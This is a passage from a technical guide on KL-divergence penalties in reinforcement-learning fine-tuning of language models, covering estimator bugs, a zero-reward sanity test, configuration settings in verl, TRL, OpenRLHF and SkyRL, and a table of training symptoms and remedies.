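A minimum response length causes the same problem, because the sampler blocks the end-of-sequence token until the response is long enough. If the policy raises that token's probability from 0.01 to 0.9, every other token's probability drops to about a tenth of its previous value, and k1 is about −2.3 on each token sampled while the block is in place. The FAQ describes the policy lowering the end-of-sequence probability, but that would make k1 positive. Its recommended settings of plain sampling with no top-k limit, top-p at 1 and no minimum length do remove both problems.

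k3 hides the bug because it is never negative. In the top-k example $r$ is 2.25, so k3 is a plausible 0.44 nats per token. Logging k1 alongside k3 reveals the problem, as does the average of $r$, which should be close to 1.

Stale samples can also make k1 negative. In an asynchronous run, the first batches all come from the starting model, which is also the reference. If the code calculates k1 with a newer policy, its average over these batches is $-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\rm ref}\|\pi)$, which is negative once the policy differs from the reference. Hugging Face's *RLOO Trainer* explains that TRL's trainer avoids this by calculating k1 with the policy that generated the batch.

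A mismatch between the generation and training software can have the same effect. When vLLM, a fast inference engine, generates the responses, TRL corrects for the mismatch by default with clipped importance weights, according to Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*. To measure the mismatch, a developer can score the same tokens with both engines just after copying the model weights from one to the other. The average log-ratio estimates $\mathrm{KL}(\mu\|\pi)$, the amount subtracted in the formula above. A mismatch of 0.001 nats per token adds up to 10 nats over a 10,000-token response.

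### The zero-reward test

A short training run with every reward set to zero tests whether the penalty pulls the policy back toward the reference, which none of these checks shows. The run lasts 50 to 100 steps and starts from a policy that differs from the reference. It is convenient to use an instruction-tuned model as the policy and its own base model as the reference. Sampling fresh responses to a fixed set of prompts and scoring them with summed k1 shows whether the KL falls.

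| Setup | Expected KL with zero reward |
|---|---|
| k1 in the reward, or k2 in the loss | Falls steadily |
| k3 in the loss | Falls, but perhaps slowly from a distant start |
| k1 in the loss | No steady fall, and may rise |
| k3 in the reward | May fall from a nearby start and rise from a distant one |
| No penalty | Stays constant |

k1 in the loss fails because its average gradient is zero. k3 in the reward can pass if the policy starts close to the reference, so the test needs one nearby start and one distant one. The run without a penalty is a control. If its KL changes, something else is moving the policy, such as an entropy bonus or weight decay. Tang and Munos's distillation runs were in effect a large version of this test, and k3 in the loss made little progress there.

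DAPO's prompt filter has to be off during the test, because with equal rewards it would discard every prompt.

The test checks the penalty's direction but not the size of β. Adam rescales gradients, so when the penalty supplies the only gradient, dividing β by ten hardly changes how fast the KL falls. You can check the size by calculating β times the summed k1 of one response by hand and comparing the result with the penalty that the code subtracts and with the reward for a correct answer.

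### Settings in four libraries

Shah and colleagues list the settings that put k1 in the reward in the training libraries verl, OpenRLHF and SkyRL. verl's *Config Explanation*, updated in October 2026, still includes both verl settings. The OpenRLHF and SkyRL names date from the paper, so they may differ in the installed version.

| Library | How to get k1 in the reward | Default penalty |
|---|---|---|
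| verl | `algorithm.use_kl_in_reward=True` and `algorithm.kl_penalty=kl` | None |
| OpenRLHF | `kl_estimator` set to `k1`, with `use_kl_loss` left unset | Depends on version |
| SkyRL | `trainer.algorithm.use_kl_in_reward=True` and `trainer.algorithm.kl_estimator_type="k1"` | Depends on version |
| TRL, RLOO trainer | Built in | β = 0.05 |
| TRL, PPO trainer | `kl_estimator="k1"`, the default | β = 0.05 |
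| TRL, GRPO trainer | Uses k3 in the loss instead | β = 0 |

The RLOO default comes from *rloo trainer*, a third-party copy of TRL's documentation. Shah and colleagues also considered a fourth library, Prime-RL, which seems to have removed its KL loss.

Default settings can leave a run with no penalty. In verl, both KL switches are off by default, so setting a coefficient alone has no effect. The default for the coefficient in the reward is also unclear, because verl's sample configuration has 0.005 and the description below it has 0.001. Setting the value explicitly removes this uncertainty.

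verl's name for k1 is `kl`, which is safe for a penalty in the reward. Choosing `kl` as `actor.kl_loss_type` selects k1 in the loss, which restrains nothing. The opposite mistake is to choose `low_var_kl`, verl's name for k3, for the penalty in the reward. TRL's PPO trainer allows the same mistake, because it accepts `k3` as the estimator and puts the penalty in the reward. For a penalty in the loss, verl's `mse` is k2, and adding a plus sign to another estimator, as in `k3+`, reports that estimator's value but uses the gradient of k2.

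verl also makes it easy to turn on the penalty in both the reward and the loss by accident. The two can evidently run together, since verl loads the reference model if either switch or both are on, although its note on `use_kl_loss` suggests that this setting replaces the penalty in the reward. With verl's default estimators, the update would combine k1 in the reward with k3 in the loss. For the token with options A and B and a policy at (0.5, 0.5), the two gradients of −0.549 and −0.400 would add up to −0.949 at equal coefficients. Shah and colleagues, by contrast, got the correct gradient with both placements when they used the same estimator in each. Explicitly setting the unwanted switch to `False` prevents the two penalties from running together.

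### Reading the curves together

Lambert considers the OLMo-2-7B run at β = 0 (no KL penalty) healthy. The run started from a base model, without supervised fine-tuning, and its curves show that the KL can rise as the policy learns and then fluctuate while the reward keeps improving. Lambert adds that a very large KL usually means a bug or a broken model.

The acceptable KL per response depends on response length. The FAQ recommends keeping the KL between 0 and 10 nats, but its sample settings limit responses to 32 tokens, and a long chain of reasoning can exceed 10 nats without anything being wrong. When the KL per response triples, the average drift per token is unchanged if the length has also tripled, but it has tripled if the length has stayed the same.

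Entropy helps to show what kind of change this is. Rearranging the earlier split of the penalty gives

$$\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}\left[-\log\pi_{\rm ref}(y\mid x)\right]=\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\rm ref})+H(\pi)$$

The cross-entropy between the policy and the reference equals the policy's entropy plus the KL, and it measures how unlikely the policy's text is under the reference. Suppose a run starts with an entropy of 0.40 nats per token and no KL, so the cross-entropy is also 0.40, and the KL later rises to 0.05. The policy could be losing variety or exploring, and the KL alone doesn't show which. If entropy has dropped to 0.10, the cross-entropy is 0.15, and the policy is mostly repeating text that was already likely under the reference. If entropy is still 0.40, the cross-entropy is 0.45, and the policy is exploring text that is less likely under the reference.

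Both terms must be measured per token, or both per response. In TRL's PPO trainer, `objective/entropy` is a sum over the response, while `policy/entropy_avg` is an average. The trainer also logs `objective/kl`, which measures the policy's total drift from the reference, and `policy/approxkl_avg`, which measures only the distance between consecutive policies.

A rising GRPO loss is no cause for alarm. With one update per batch, the advantages in each group cancel, so the reported loss is just β times the KL, as a reply in the forum thread *Huggingface trl GRPO loss is always zero* explains. The advantages cancel exactly if the loss is averaged within each response first, but only approximately if it is averaged over all tokens in the batch.

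Response length should be monitored alongside the reward. If both rise while more responses hit the token limit, the policy may be padding its answers, or the limit may be too low. Reading a few responses usually shows which.

### Logging the KL when β is zero

Without a penalty, the KL is still useful for comparing runs, predicting forgetting and noticing when the policy starts to drift without an increase in reward, but many libraries stop recording it. TRL's GRPO trainer logs the KL only if β is nonzero, and Unsloth's *Advanced Reinforcement Learning Documentation* notes that the reference model isn't loaded at β = 0.

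Setting β to about $10^{-8}$ in TRL's GRPO trainer turns KL logging back on with practically no effect on the update. This is unsafe if the penalty is in the reward and the code divides by the group's standard deviation, because the division cancels β on prompts whose responses all get the same reward before the penalty. A separate script can instead score a sample of responses at each saved checkpoint. At the earlier estimate of 0.14 seconds per response for a 7B model, scoring 256 responses of 4,000 tokens with the reference model takes about 36 seconds on one GPU.

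### Symptoms and remedies

Comparing k1 with k3 separates two common causes of a spike in the KL. The earlier token with a k3 of 9,990, to which the policy gave almost no probability, has a k1 of only −9.2. If only k3 jumps, a few such tokens are probably responsible, but if both jump, the policy itself has moved away from the reference model. In that case, `val/ratio` in TRL's PPO trainer should show whether the updates are too large, since it normally stays near 1.

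| Symptom | Likely cause | First remedy |
|---|---|---|
| KL above zero at the first step | Different temperatures, dropout or the wrong reference checkpoint | Score the same tokens with both models under identical settings |
| KL exactly zero throughout | The reference shares the policy's weights, or its LoRA adapters are on | Compare the reference's scores on fixed text with those saved before training |
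| KL stuck near zero and reward flat | β too large or learning rate too small | Repeat a short run with β ten times smaller, then raise the learning rate if nothing changes |
| Average k1 persistently negative | Samples come from a different distribution from the one scored | Turn off truncated sampling, match the temperatures and score with the policy that generated the batch |
| KL rising while reward stays flat | k1 in the loss, or a learning rate that is too high | Run the zero-reward test |
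| KL rising while held-out quality falls | The policy is exploiting the reward or overfitting | Return to the best checkpoint and read its later responses before changing β |
| Spike in k3 but not in k1 | A few tokens that the policy has almost ruled out | Find those tokens, and try k2 if the penalty is in the loss |
| Spike in both k1 and k3 | An update that was too large, or a faulty batch | Go back to the last good checkpoint, inspect the batch and lower the learning rate |
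| Adaptive β growing without limit | k1 in the loss, or a budget per token compared with a KL per response | Cap β, check the units and run the zero-reward test |
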